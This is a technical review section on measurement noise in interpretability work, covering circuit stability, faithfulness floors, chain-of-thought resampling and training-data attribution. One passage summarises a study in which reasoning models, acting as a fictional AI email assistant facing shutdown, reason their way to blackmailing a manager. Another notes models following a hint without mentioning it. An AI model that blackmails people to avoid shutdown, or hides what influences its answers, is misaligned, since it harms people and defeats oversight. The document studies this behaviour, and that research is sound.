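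Low overlap between circuits is, on its own, weak evidence that task variants use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant was also faithful on the other. Circuits were faithful in both directions for 43 pairs (median Jaccard index 0.54), in one direction for 86 (0.55), and in neither for 7 (0.45). Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts reach only 0.58, so most of the apparent difference between variants in the first two groups could come from sampling. The comparison is rough, because circuits found on full prompt sets would overlap more than 0.58, and some pairs of variants overlapped by as much as 0.86. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, partly because their indices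 were low (0.30 to 0.48) but mainly because neither circuit was faithful on the other variant.

Conversely, circuits can differ in their edges and still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. For each model, they did three independent runs for each of five ways of choosing the words, which came from different frequency bands in the training data. Circuits from different bands had different edges, but the edges found only in one band also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly separated the two circuits.

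*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar result for circuits used to change a model's behaviour. Circuits found from new samples of examples had Jaccard indices of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors, computed by averaging over each circuit's features, had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. These figures come from only two samples, but the result makes sense because an average changes little when a few of its members do.

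A circuit is therefore much noisier as a reference list of important edges than as a way to reproduce the behaviour.

### Remedies for unstable circuits

The simplest proposal, from Méloux and colleagues, is to rerun circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap samples and publish the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum index for calling a circuit stable, well above their own bootstrap average of 0.56.

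Better edge scores can also help. The usual method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between a prompt and a corrupted version of it, weighting the steps equally. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how far the edge's activation moved in that step. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found that the circuits from the four sets agreed with each other at least as well as they did with EAP-IG, and often better. Their method does not address differences between templates.

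Other proposals rerun the discovery and keep what recurs. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn the idea into a guarantee. They delete each prompt with probability *p*, run the discovery on the remaining prompts, and repeat this many times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and stays out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains. With high confidence, the decisions that remain would be the same for any prompt set that differs by up to *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

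r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋.

If τ is 0.95 and *p* is 0.9, *r* is 5. If *p* is 0.5, *r* is 0 and the guarantee covers no changes. Protecting against even five changed prompts therefore requires runs that each use about a tenth of the data. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones at the same or better accuracy. The guarantee does not cover a prompt set written from entirely new templates.

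Stable edges are also not necessarily the important ones. *CIRCUS* (2026) extracted circuits under 25 settings of the discovery procedure and kept the 625 edges, 2.5% of the total, that appeared under all of them. The discovery method's influence scores for these edges averaged about 70 times those of edges that appeared only once. But the Spearman correlation between an edge's stability and its measured ablation effect was only 0.29. Agreement between runs mostly confirms the method's own scores, so it can't replace the ablations.

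Researchers still disagree about how to treat rewording. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, which divides the noise from wording by the square root of the number of paraphrases. It then uses a matrix decomposition to keep the gradient directions the prompts share. In GPT-2 small, the ten highest-scoring attention heads all belonged to the circuit earlier researchers had found for the task of naming a recipient.

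Averaging over paraphrases works if they share one mechanism. If they do not, it can mix several mechanisms without any sign in the scores. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes. To avoid such mixing, they group prompts by the pattern of their edge scores, then find one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test and do not claim that each one is a separate mechanism.

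### Noise floors for faithfulness

The measured faithfulness of a fixed circuit varies with the choice of test prompts. To estimate this variation, Rai and colleagues drew pairs of bootstrap samples from the 200 test prompts for each task variant and computed the difference in the same circuit's faithfulness between the two samples. They defined the noise floor as the 95th percentile of the absolute differences across 2,000 pairs. Across 49 combinations of variant and model, the median floor was 5.6 percentage points, with a range from 1.3 to 21.9. Floors were lowest for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.3 to 3.1 points, and highest for the box task in Qwen2.5-7B.

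A difference between two samples varies more than a single score. If the errors are roughly normal, a floor of 5.6 points corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points for one faithfulness score, and the highest floor to about 8. Rai and colleagues count a circuit as failing on another variant only if the shortfall is larger than both variants' floors. The floor holds the circuit fixed, so it leaves out the extra variation a researcher would see by finding the circuit again on new prompts.

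The floor was about 122 points for another variant, in which the prompts described objects in coloured boxes and asked Qwen2.5-7B what was in one of them. The faithfulness formula divides by m_all − m_none, the gap between the intact model's margin and its margin with every component replaced. The two margins were almost equal on these prompts, so tiny changes in either changed the ratio greatly.

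In a hypothetical case where m_all is 3 and m_none is −1, an error of 0.1 in the circuit's margin changes faithfulness by 0.025, or 2.5 points. If m_all is 1.05 and m_none is 1.00, the same error changes it by 2, or 200 points. Rai and colleagues could not have detected any shortfall against a floor of 122 points, so they excluded the one pair of variants that involved these prompts.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem with single prompts. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. For one prompt it was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they added more edges. Such extreme values came mostly from prompts on which the full model's behaviour changed very little between the normal and the corrupted input, which again makes the denominator small. Without the division, the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller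 on prompts with a small denominator. The extreme scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the circuit is missing important edges.

### Random replacements in heart ultrasound

The replacement can add noise even when the inputs stay the same. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* tests two models that take a 32-frame ultrasound clip and estimate what share of its blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. To find out whether the models use the ventricle at all, Han and Kim replaced it with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the same image, and did the same to a control region of equal area. A patient's ablation effect is the change in the estimate from replacing the ventricle, minus the change from replacing the control region.

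Each run draws new pixels and a new control region, so the effect varies from run to run. For every patient Han and Kim ran two independent batches, A and B, of three draws each, and estimated the reliability of all six draws together as

reliability = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2).

The covariance between the batches contains only the variation they share, which is the true variation between patients. The variance of their average also contains the remaining noise. If the batches have equal variances, the formula is the same as the Spearman–Brown formula for two halves.

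Han and Kim report reliabilities of 0.899, 0.957 and 0.981 for three ablation conditions, and correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 between the batches. The correlations fit the two higher reliabilities, but 0.899 implies a correlation of about 0.82, unless the effects in one batch were spread about 1.6 times as widely as in the other. Han and Kim estimate that the resulting attenuation is under 3% for contrasts between groups of patients. A correlation would shrink by about 5% at the lowest reliability, which limits it to 0.95. Both reductions are small compared with the differences that the study reports.

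With noise largely ruled out, the main results are easier to trust. Replacing the ventricle changed one model's estimate six times as much as replacing the control region, and the other's only twice as much. Han and Kim then asked whether an attribution map's overlap with an expert's outline of the ventricle, the usual test of such maps, identifies the patients for whom the model relies on the ventricle. For the second model it did no better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reference is reliable enough that its noise can't explain such a low score.

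The choice of frames mattered far more than the random draws. The experts had outlined the ventricle in only two frames of each clip, and when Han and Kim replaced it in just those two, the second model recovered the information from the other 30. Its estimate therefore changed no more than for the control region (0.0173 against 0.0182), which would wrongly suggest that the model ignores the ventricle. Repeating the two-frame ablation would have given the same misleading result each time. Repetition would also miss a bug like the one Huang found in an existing ablation routine, whose effects correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones.

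### Where the noise comes from and what it costs to reduce

Using too few prompts is the most common cause of noise and the easiest to fix. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to Basavaraj and Kumar's split-half values gives a rough estimate that their edit would need about 150 documents in GPT-2 and about 800 in Pythia-160M to reach a reliability of 0.90. Each document requires one run per head, so for models of the same size, 800 documents take more than five times as much compute as 150. *Seeing Through Circuits* found that circuits also became steadily more stable as the number of images increased.

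Small effects are harder to deal with because they depend on the model and the edit. Removing one direction from a head's output will usually change the loss less than removing the whole head, so Basavaraj and Kumar's results may understate the reliability of ordinary head ablation. Circuits have the same problem at the cut-off, where many edges have similar scores. Researchers can partly avoid it by comparing scores instead of lists of selected edges, or by reporting results separately for the few components with large effects.

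Random replacements add noise, which more draws can reduce without new inputs. If the six draws in the ultrasound study were equally noisy, the reliabilities with a single draw would have been about 0.60, 0.79 and 0.90 instead of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98. A fixed replacement such as the mean output avoids this noise but measures a slightly different effect. The amount of randomness also affects the results. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each word, and varied its strength from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2, and the set of important components shifted as the strength changed. Taking more draws at one strength would not show which strength is right.

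Normalisation is a separate source of error, because dividing by a number near zero can produce a very large error even when the margins are precise. The denominator is the change in the model's margin when everything is ablated, and if the true change is tiny, more prompts help little. Researchers should check the denominator before computing a ratio and report the raw margin differences alongside the ratio. Otherwise a few prompts or task variants with denominators near zero can dominate an average over many.

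## What happens when the behaviour being measured is sampled text?

Ablating an attention head on a fixed prompt gives the same number every time, but sampled text differs from run to run. The differences can be especially large for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. One different word near the start can change the next few thousand words.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much one passage in the prompt contributes to a model's answer. The model answers "yes" in 58 of 100 runs with the passage and in 49 of 100 without it. The ablation effect is the difference between two distributions of answers, and the researcher has only an estimate of each. Removing a step from a chain of thought raises the same problem, because the model has to regenerate everything after it.

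### The error in a change of answer rate

If a model gives some answer with probability p, the share of n runs that end in that answer has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of the two conditions add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With 100 runs per condition and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the rates is √(0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. The 9-point drop in the example is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

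| Runs per condition | Standard error near 50% | Standard error near 90% | 95% margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 points | 9.5 points | ±31 points |
| 50 | 10.0 | 6.0 | ±20 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 4.2 | ±14 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 1.9 | ±6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | ±2 |

Some steps have effects far above these margins. In a geometry problem from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a step in which the model questioned the coordinates of one point raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. With 50 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the increase is more than five standard errors. But Du, Hoyle and colleagues found that steps with a clear effect are fairly rare. An effect of 2 points would need about 5,000 runs per condition to be two standard errors from zero.

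### Resampling a reasoning step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a way to measure how much each sentence of a chain of thought affects the final answer. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The attempts had 144 sentences on average. For each sentence, the procedure is:

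1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence in place of the original.
2. Cut the text just after the sentence and let the model continue 100 times from there.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 whose new sentence means much the same as the original. A separate model turns both sentences into vectors, and a continuation stays only if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data.
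4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of final answers. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ.

Without step 3, a sentence that the model nearly always writes at that point would look unimportant, because most of the replacements would be paraphrases of it. But the filter discards about half of the runs on average, which raises the standard error of a change in answer rate from 7 to nearly 9 points. If only ten dissimilar continuations remain, the standard error is about 17 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates have high variance with fewer than about ten. The filter also discards more runs for computations than for plans or expressions of doubt.

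Sampling noise biases estimates of KL divergence upward because a divergence can't be negative. Errors in a measured change in answer rate can go in either direction, so they cancel over many sentences. For two samples of n runs from the same distribution over K possible answers, the estimated divergence averages roughly (K − 1)/n nats when no answer is very rare. With 100 runs per sample and two answers, a sentence with no effect therefore scores about 0.01 on average, which is about what a true change from 50% to 57% would give. More runs per sentence reduce this bias, but averaging over more sentences does not.

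Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to go back and check, had higher divergences than computations or recalled facts. The upward error can't explain this result, because it is larger where fewer continuations survive the filter and so would raise the divergences of computations more. The result held in a second model on the same ten problems, though that is a small sample of mathematics.

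Effect estimates for neighbouring sentences also share noise, because the same batch of runs is used to measure accuracy after sentence 12 and before sentence 13. If that batch happens to contain too many correct answers, sentence 12 will seem to help and sentence 13 will seem to hurt by the same amount. The filter weakens this correlation but does not remove it.

The same runs can show how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues compared how often a sentence like the later one appears when the model keeps the earlier sentence and when it replaces it. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of one later check by 0.32. Four earlier sentences each raised the probability of a different check by 0.06 to 0.12. These effects are at most two standard errors and could partly be chance. A text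 of 144 sentences has about 10,000 pairs of sentences, so a test at the usual 5% level would flag around 500 of them even if no sentence had any effect.

### When the removed content comes back

When a sentence is removed, the model often restates its idea a few sentences later. The answer then hardly changes, so the sentence looks unimportant even if the idea was essential. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where an AI email assistant learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

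They measured a sentence's resilience as the number of times they had to resample before its content stayed out of the rest of the text. They then recomputed the divergence using only continuations in which nothing similar appeared later. Statements of self-preservation, such as saying that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. Their divergences were also only about 0.001 to 0.003, clearly lower than those of planning sentences. With the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, all categories had looked about equally important.

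A divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a change from 50% to 54%, which is too small to detect with 100 runs. It is also below the 0.01 that chance alone would produce for an evenly split answer. Values this low can arise when nearly all runs end the same way, or when the calculation smooths the counts. They support the conclusion that these sentences have little effect in this scenario, but they can't be used to rank the sentences. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

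Keeping only runs where the content never reappears partly selects them by outcome, because a run without a renewed plan to blackmail probably won't end in blackmail. This selection may account for some of the high score for planning sentences, and more runs would not correct it.

Replacing a sentence by hand avoids the repeated resampling, but it measures the effect of text the model might not have written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising doubts. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other models or other runs, mostly had effects near zero. Sentences the model had produced at that point had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases removed blackmail entirely. The model was more likely to ignore text that did not fit what it had been writing.

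### Spreading the runs over more text

Researchers can learn more from a fixed number of runs if they don't need a precise estimate for every sentence. In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues asked a model whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of CV and candidate name, and resampled only once from each sentence. A single pair of runs gives almost no information, since the standard deviation of the difference is up to 71 percentage points. They then grouped similar sentences from different texts into 32 clusters per CV and averaged the change in the "yes" rate over each cluster. For a cluster that occurs 400 times, the standard error falls to at most about 3.5 points. The average also covers many chains of thought, whereas 100 runs per sentence of one text describe only that text.

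Du and colleagues instead pool neighbouring steps of the same text. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means the probability that the model reaches its original final answer after writing the step, minus that probability just before the step. They estimated these probabilities from 50 runs at every step, using small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems. Unlike a divergence, an advantage can be negative, so its errors average out. They apply no similarity filter, so a step that the model would almost certainly have written anyway has an advantage near zero, even if the answer depends on it.

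Testing each step separately works badly because chains of thought can have hundreds of steps. At the 5% level, 300 steps without any effect would produce about 15 false positives, and a stricter test would miss real effects. Du and colleagues instead assume that the probability stays flat over stretches of text and occasionally jumps. An algorithm finds the jumps, with a penalty set so that it reports a false one in only 2% of simulated flat series. A jump counts as consequential if the probability that it exceeds 10 points is at least 95%. A flat stretch of 20 steps contains 1,000 runs, so the standard error of its level is about 1.6 points, compared with 7 for a single step.

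Pooling over stretches of text misses an effect that builds up slowly. Macar and colleagues found such an effect when they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied longer and longer openings of them into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. If a hint raises the hinted answer's rate by 30 percentage points over 60 sentences, each sentence adds half a point on average, and detecting an effect of that size at two standard errors would take 80,000 runs per condition. Detecting the total effect would take only about 22.

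### How well do cheaper methods agree with resampling?

Resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence text takes about 14,000 continuations, so Bogdan and colleagues tried two substitutes that need less computation. The first scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The second keeps the text fixed, blocks all attention to one sentence, and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change in each later sentence.

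| Cheaper method | Mean Spearman correlation with resampling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from selected heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Blocked attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocked attention, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The correlation for blocked attention was positive in 19 of the 20 texts, so there is a real relationship. Bogdan and colleagues consider its size substantial, partly because the resampling measure is noisy. For noise in the resampling to reduce a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.20, the reliability of the resampled effects would have to be about 0.06. This estimate is rough because it uses the formula for Pearson correlations. Reliability could be that low for the many sentence pairs with no real connection. The two methods also measure different things, since blocked attention captures direct effects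 and resampling includes everything that follows from a changed sentence.

Asking another language model which steps mattered also takes little compute, and researchers often do it to diagnose errors or to supervise training. Du and colleagues compared such judgements with the effects they had measured. Capable judges did better than a baseline that uses only how common consequential steps are, but stayed well below the noise ceiling. Training a model for the task brought it close to the ceiling on responses with a wrong final answer, but on correct responses it recovered only a small part of the available signal.

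The ceiling already allows for the noise in labels from 50 runs per step, so the remaining gap means either that the judges are poor readers or that the text does not contain the information. Du and colleagues favour the second explanation. In the geometry problem, an earlier step about whether the model had made an error in the setup reads much like the step that raised the probability to 94%, but it had no effect.

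### Holding the response fixed

There is no sampling noise when the model scores existing text instead of generating new text. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure how removing a sentence from a prompt changes the probability of an existing answer. The result is the same on every run, apart from rounding differences.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to every step of a chain of thought. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one step at a time and records the average log-probability of each later step, then fits a linear model that predicts each step's log-probability from which earlier steps are present. The number of passes through the model grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a text with 144 steps and a short question needs roughly 150 passes, none of which generates text. On a set of school mathematics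 problems, AttriCoT's scores predicted how deletions changed the model's behaviour up to 15–30% better than the blocked-attention method from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model.

Resampling measures what the model would have written without a step, while fixed-response scoring measures only how likely the text it did write would have been. In one problem from *Thought Anchors*, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It heads for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposes converting the number to decimal in sentence 13, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a large jump in accuracy at that sentence. With the response fixed, deleting sentence 13 would leave the whole decimal calculation in place, and the model could read the answer off it. The deletion would probably make the first line of the calculation less likely but hardly affect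 the final answer.

Wei and colleagues present fixed-response scoring as a way to explain a particular text that a user sees, and resampling as a way to study the distribution of texts a model could produce. Neither can replace the other, so a low correlation between them need not mean either is inaccurate.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* uses a fixed response to find where a hint in the prompt acts inside a model. Two models judged ethical dilemmas with and without a hint that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. The hint lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The responses seldom mentioned the hint, so reading them would not show where it had acted.

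The study therefore ran each response through the model under both prompts and compared the next-word probabilities at every position. It then trained a small network that edits the model's activations at each word, so that the probabilities under one prompt match those under the other. The study scored each edit with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from no edit to the full edit. To check the scores, the study removed one edit at a time and measured how much worse the match became. It did this for ten edits per sequence, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random.

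| Model | Integrated gradients | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The figures are median Spearman correlations with the ablation effects. The size of the edit is a useful baseline, since large edits tend to have large effects. Integrated gradients did better than this baseline in both models, but half of the edits were chosen because integrated gradients scored them highly, which spreads out its scores and raises its correlation. With only ten edits, a correlation of 0.58 in a single sequence has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so only the median over many sequences is informative.

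The ablations test the trained edits, not the original model, and in DeepSeek the edits reproduced only 48% of the hint's effect on the probabilities. So the study then patched activations in the original models.

### Hosted models that do not repeat themselves

Fixing the response does not remove the noise from commercial servers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how much this noise matters in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of whether an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can explain the behaviour of a closed one. They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt. They measured the ablation effect as the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false", so the models wrote no text. Across the 55 pairs among 11 models, the median squared correlation (r²) between the two models' effects was 0.451.

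Running the whole experiment five times tested whether noise explained the low agreement. The correlation between a model's results from different runs is the reliability of a single run.

| Model | Pearson, run to run | Spearman, run to run | Pearson, repeats against a run two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Three hosted Llama models | 0.996–1.000 | 0.983–0.993 | 0.996–0.999 |
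| GPT-4o | 0.953 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

The ceiling on r² for a pair of models is the product of their reliabilities. The lowest ceiling is 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913, for GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. When Chlenski and colleagues divided each pair's r² by its ceiling, the median rose only from 0.451 to 0.455, so run-to-run noise explains almost none of the disagreement between models. The Spearman correlations are lower because most sentences have effects near zero, and their order changes from run to run.

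Repeat runs close together can miss a larger source of variation. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but they correlated at only 0.925 with the run from two months earlier, presumably because Google had changed the model or the way it serves it. The changes over two months are still too small to explain the disagreement between models. With the two-month correlations, the ceiling for the two GPT models would be about 0.83, and dividing the overall median by that would give only 0.54.

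The open models provide a separate check because they have no run-to-run noise. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median r² between open models fell from 0.399 to 0.165, about as much as for pairs that included a hosted model. The models therefore do respond differently to the loss of a word. They agreed more when an answer depended on one sentence. In the third of the questions where the open model Qwen 2.5-14B depended most on a single passage sentence, its top sentence matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest.

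Missing data had a much larger effect than noise. The hosted models return only the 19 most likely next words, and when a model is almost certain of "true", the list may not include "false". Chlenski and colleagues left out the sentences where this happened. When they instead filled the gaps with an extreme value, the median r² between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. For GPT-4.1, the filled-in values made up 15% of the sentences but 81% of the variance, so the score mostly reflected which values were missing. Leaving those sentences out also has a drawback, because it removes the ones on which the hosted model is most confident.

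## How is retraining noise handled when training data is ablated?

To measure the effect of removing training data, researchers have to separate it from the effect of the random seed. They need to do this with as few retrainings as possible, because each new sample of the trained model takes a whole training run rather than the seconds it takes to sample more text.

### Why researchers rarely remove one example at a time

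The obvious way to ablate a training example is to retrain the model without it (leave-one-out retraining), and early tests of influence functions tried to approximate this. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reviews these attempts. Koh and Liang (2017) and Basu and colleagues (2020) trained a finished model for some extra steps without the example, and Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. Later work objected that the extra steps themselves change the model, especially if it has not converged, so these tests may have measured the effect of the extra training rather than the effect of removing the example.

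Averaging results over several models retrained from scratch with different seeds can still leave noise. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats the trained model as a random draw from a distribution, so the effect of removing an example is also a random variable. Bae and colleagues report that Nguyen, Seo and Oh found that retraining noise often overshadows the effect of removing a single example. A low correlation between influence functions and leave-one-out effects may therefore be weak evidence about how accurate influence functions are.

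Removing many examples at once helps because it makes the model's output vary more, while the noise from the seed stays about the same size. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose the effects of training examples add up, as most attribution methods assume. In a random half of the data, each example is present with probability ½, so it contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ of its squared effect to the variance of the output. Over random halves of N examples, that variance is about N/4 times the average squared effect of a single example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, the factor is 12,500.

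Individual effects can still be estimated from such subsets. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye et al., 2025) credits Feldman and Zhang with the simplest method, which is to train many models on random subsets and compare the average output of models that saw an example with that of models that did not. Every model then contributes to the estimate for every example.

### The linear datamodeling score, step by step

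In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear function for each test image that predicts a model's output from the list of training examples it saw. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, at about 17 seconds per model on one GPU. To check the predictions, they trained 100 further models on each held-out subset and averaged their outputs. The Pearson correlation between predicted and averaged outputs was above 0.99. This figure pools 10,000 images whose outputs differ widely, so it is higher than the typical correlation for a single image.

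Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) turned the check into a score for any attribution method in *TRAK*, which also introduced an attribution method of that name. Their procedure for the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
2. Train five models on each subset, with different seeds.
3. Pick a test example and record how strongly each model favours the correct answer, as the log-odds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Average over the five models for each subset.
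4. Predict each subset's output by summing the attribution method's scores for the examples in it.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averaged outputs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 2,000 test examples and average the correlations.

Step 4 uses only the sum of the scores, so a method also loses points when the true effects do not add up.

The procedure needs 500 trained models. Training them on one processor would take two to three hours for the fast classifiers in *Datamodels*, but three weeks if each run takes an hour. Researchers save and reuse the models because the same ones can be used for every test example and every attribution method.

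Bae and colleagues kept the 100 subsets but used between five and 100 seeds per subset, depending on the task. They used as many seeds as they could because additional seeds made the reference less noisy, which improved the scores of several attribution methods even though the methods themselves had not changed.

### How much noise five seeds leave

Vary and colleagues measured this noise with much larger banks. They used 300 subsets with 40 seeds each for CIFAR-10, and 400 subsets with 20 seeds each for two language tasks. The first task is QNLI, in which the language model BERT classifies whether a passage answers a question. The second is further training of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

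The table gives the median noise-to-signal ratio over test examples and the Pearson correlation that a perfect method could reach at that ratio, according to the attenuation formula.

| Task | Noise-to-signal ratio of one retraining | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

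On CIFAR-10, the seed affects a single model's output more than which half of the data the model was trained on. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 models start from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 start from the same pretrained weights in every run. The ceilings are only a guide, because the ratio varies across test examples and LDS averages over all of them.

Scores from studies with different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable. Park and colleagues used five seeds on CIFAR-10, and Bae and colleagues used 20. If the ratio were 3.43 in both studies, the same method would score about 20% higher with 20 seeds.

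The ratio is much higher for single examples. If it is 3.43 for random halves and single-example effects have a variance 12,500 times smaller, it is about 43,000 for single examples. A researcher would need to retrain about 43,000 times without a given example to make the noise in its measured effect as small as the typical difference between examples. Some examples have far larger effects, which take fewer retrainings to measure. Measuring the effect of removing a chosen group takes fewer still, because its members' effects point the same way. Ilyas and colleagues found that for about half of a sample of CIFAR-10 test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images was enough to make models misclassify the image on average.

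### Correcting for the retraining noise

Averaging over more seeds reduces retraining noise but never removes it. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from how much repeated runs differ and subtract it, using as few as two seeds per subset. This invented case has one test example and four subsets.

| Subset | Output, seed 1 | Output, seed 2 | Mean | Variance between seeds | Sum of attribution scores |
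|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| C | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| D | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

1. Average the variances between seeds. The result, 0.25, estimates the noise variance of one retraining.
2. Compute the variance of the four means, which is 0.656.
3. Each mean covers two seeds, so it still contains a noise variance of 0.25/2 = 0.125. Subtracting this leaves 0.531 as the estimated variance of the true effects.
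4. Compute the covariance between the means and the summed scores (0.215) and the variance of the summed scores (0.097).
5. Divide the covariance by √(0.097 × 0.531). The corrected Pearson correlation is 0.95, compared with 0.85 without the correction.

Researchers may also want a score they can compare with published ones, which mostly use five seeds. They can get one by adding the noise expected with five seeds back into the corrected score of 0.95. The noise-to-signal ratio in the example is 0.25/0.531 = 0.47, so the method would be expected to score 0.95/√(1 + 0.47/5) = 0.91.

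Vary and colleagues tested this reconstruction on all three tasks. It needed 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings than ordinary five-seed averaging to reach the same accuracy, depending on the task and attribution method. They compared most of the methods at a typical error of 0.01 in the LDS. The target was the five-seed score, which is too low on CIFAR-10.

### More seeds or more subsets

With a budget of 500 retrainings, a researcher can train on 100 subsets with five seeds each, on 25 subsets with 20 seeds, or on 250 subsets with two. Fewer seeds leave more noise in each output, while fewer subsets make the correlation itself less precise. Let N be the total number of retrainings, R the number of seeds per subset and λ the noise-to-signal ratio. Without the correction, the typical error of the Pearson LDS is, up to constant factors, at most

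√(R/N) + λ/R.

The first term comes from having only N/R subsets, and the second from the remaining noise. The best R grows in proportion to λ^(2/3) · N^(1/3), so noisier tasks and larger budgets call for more seeds. At that R, the error bound falls in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many retrainings.

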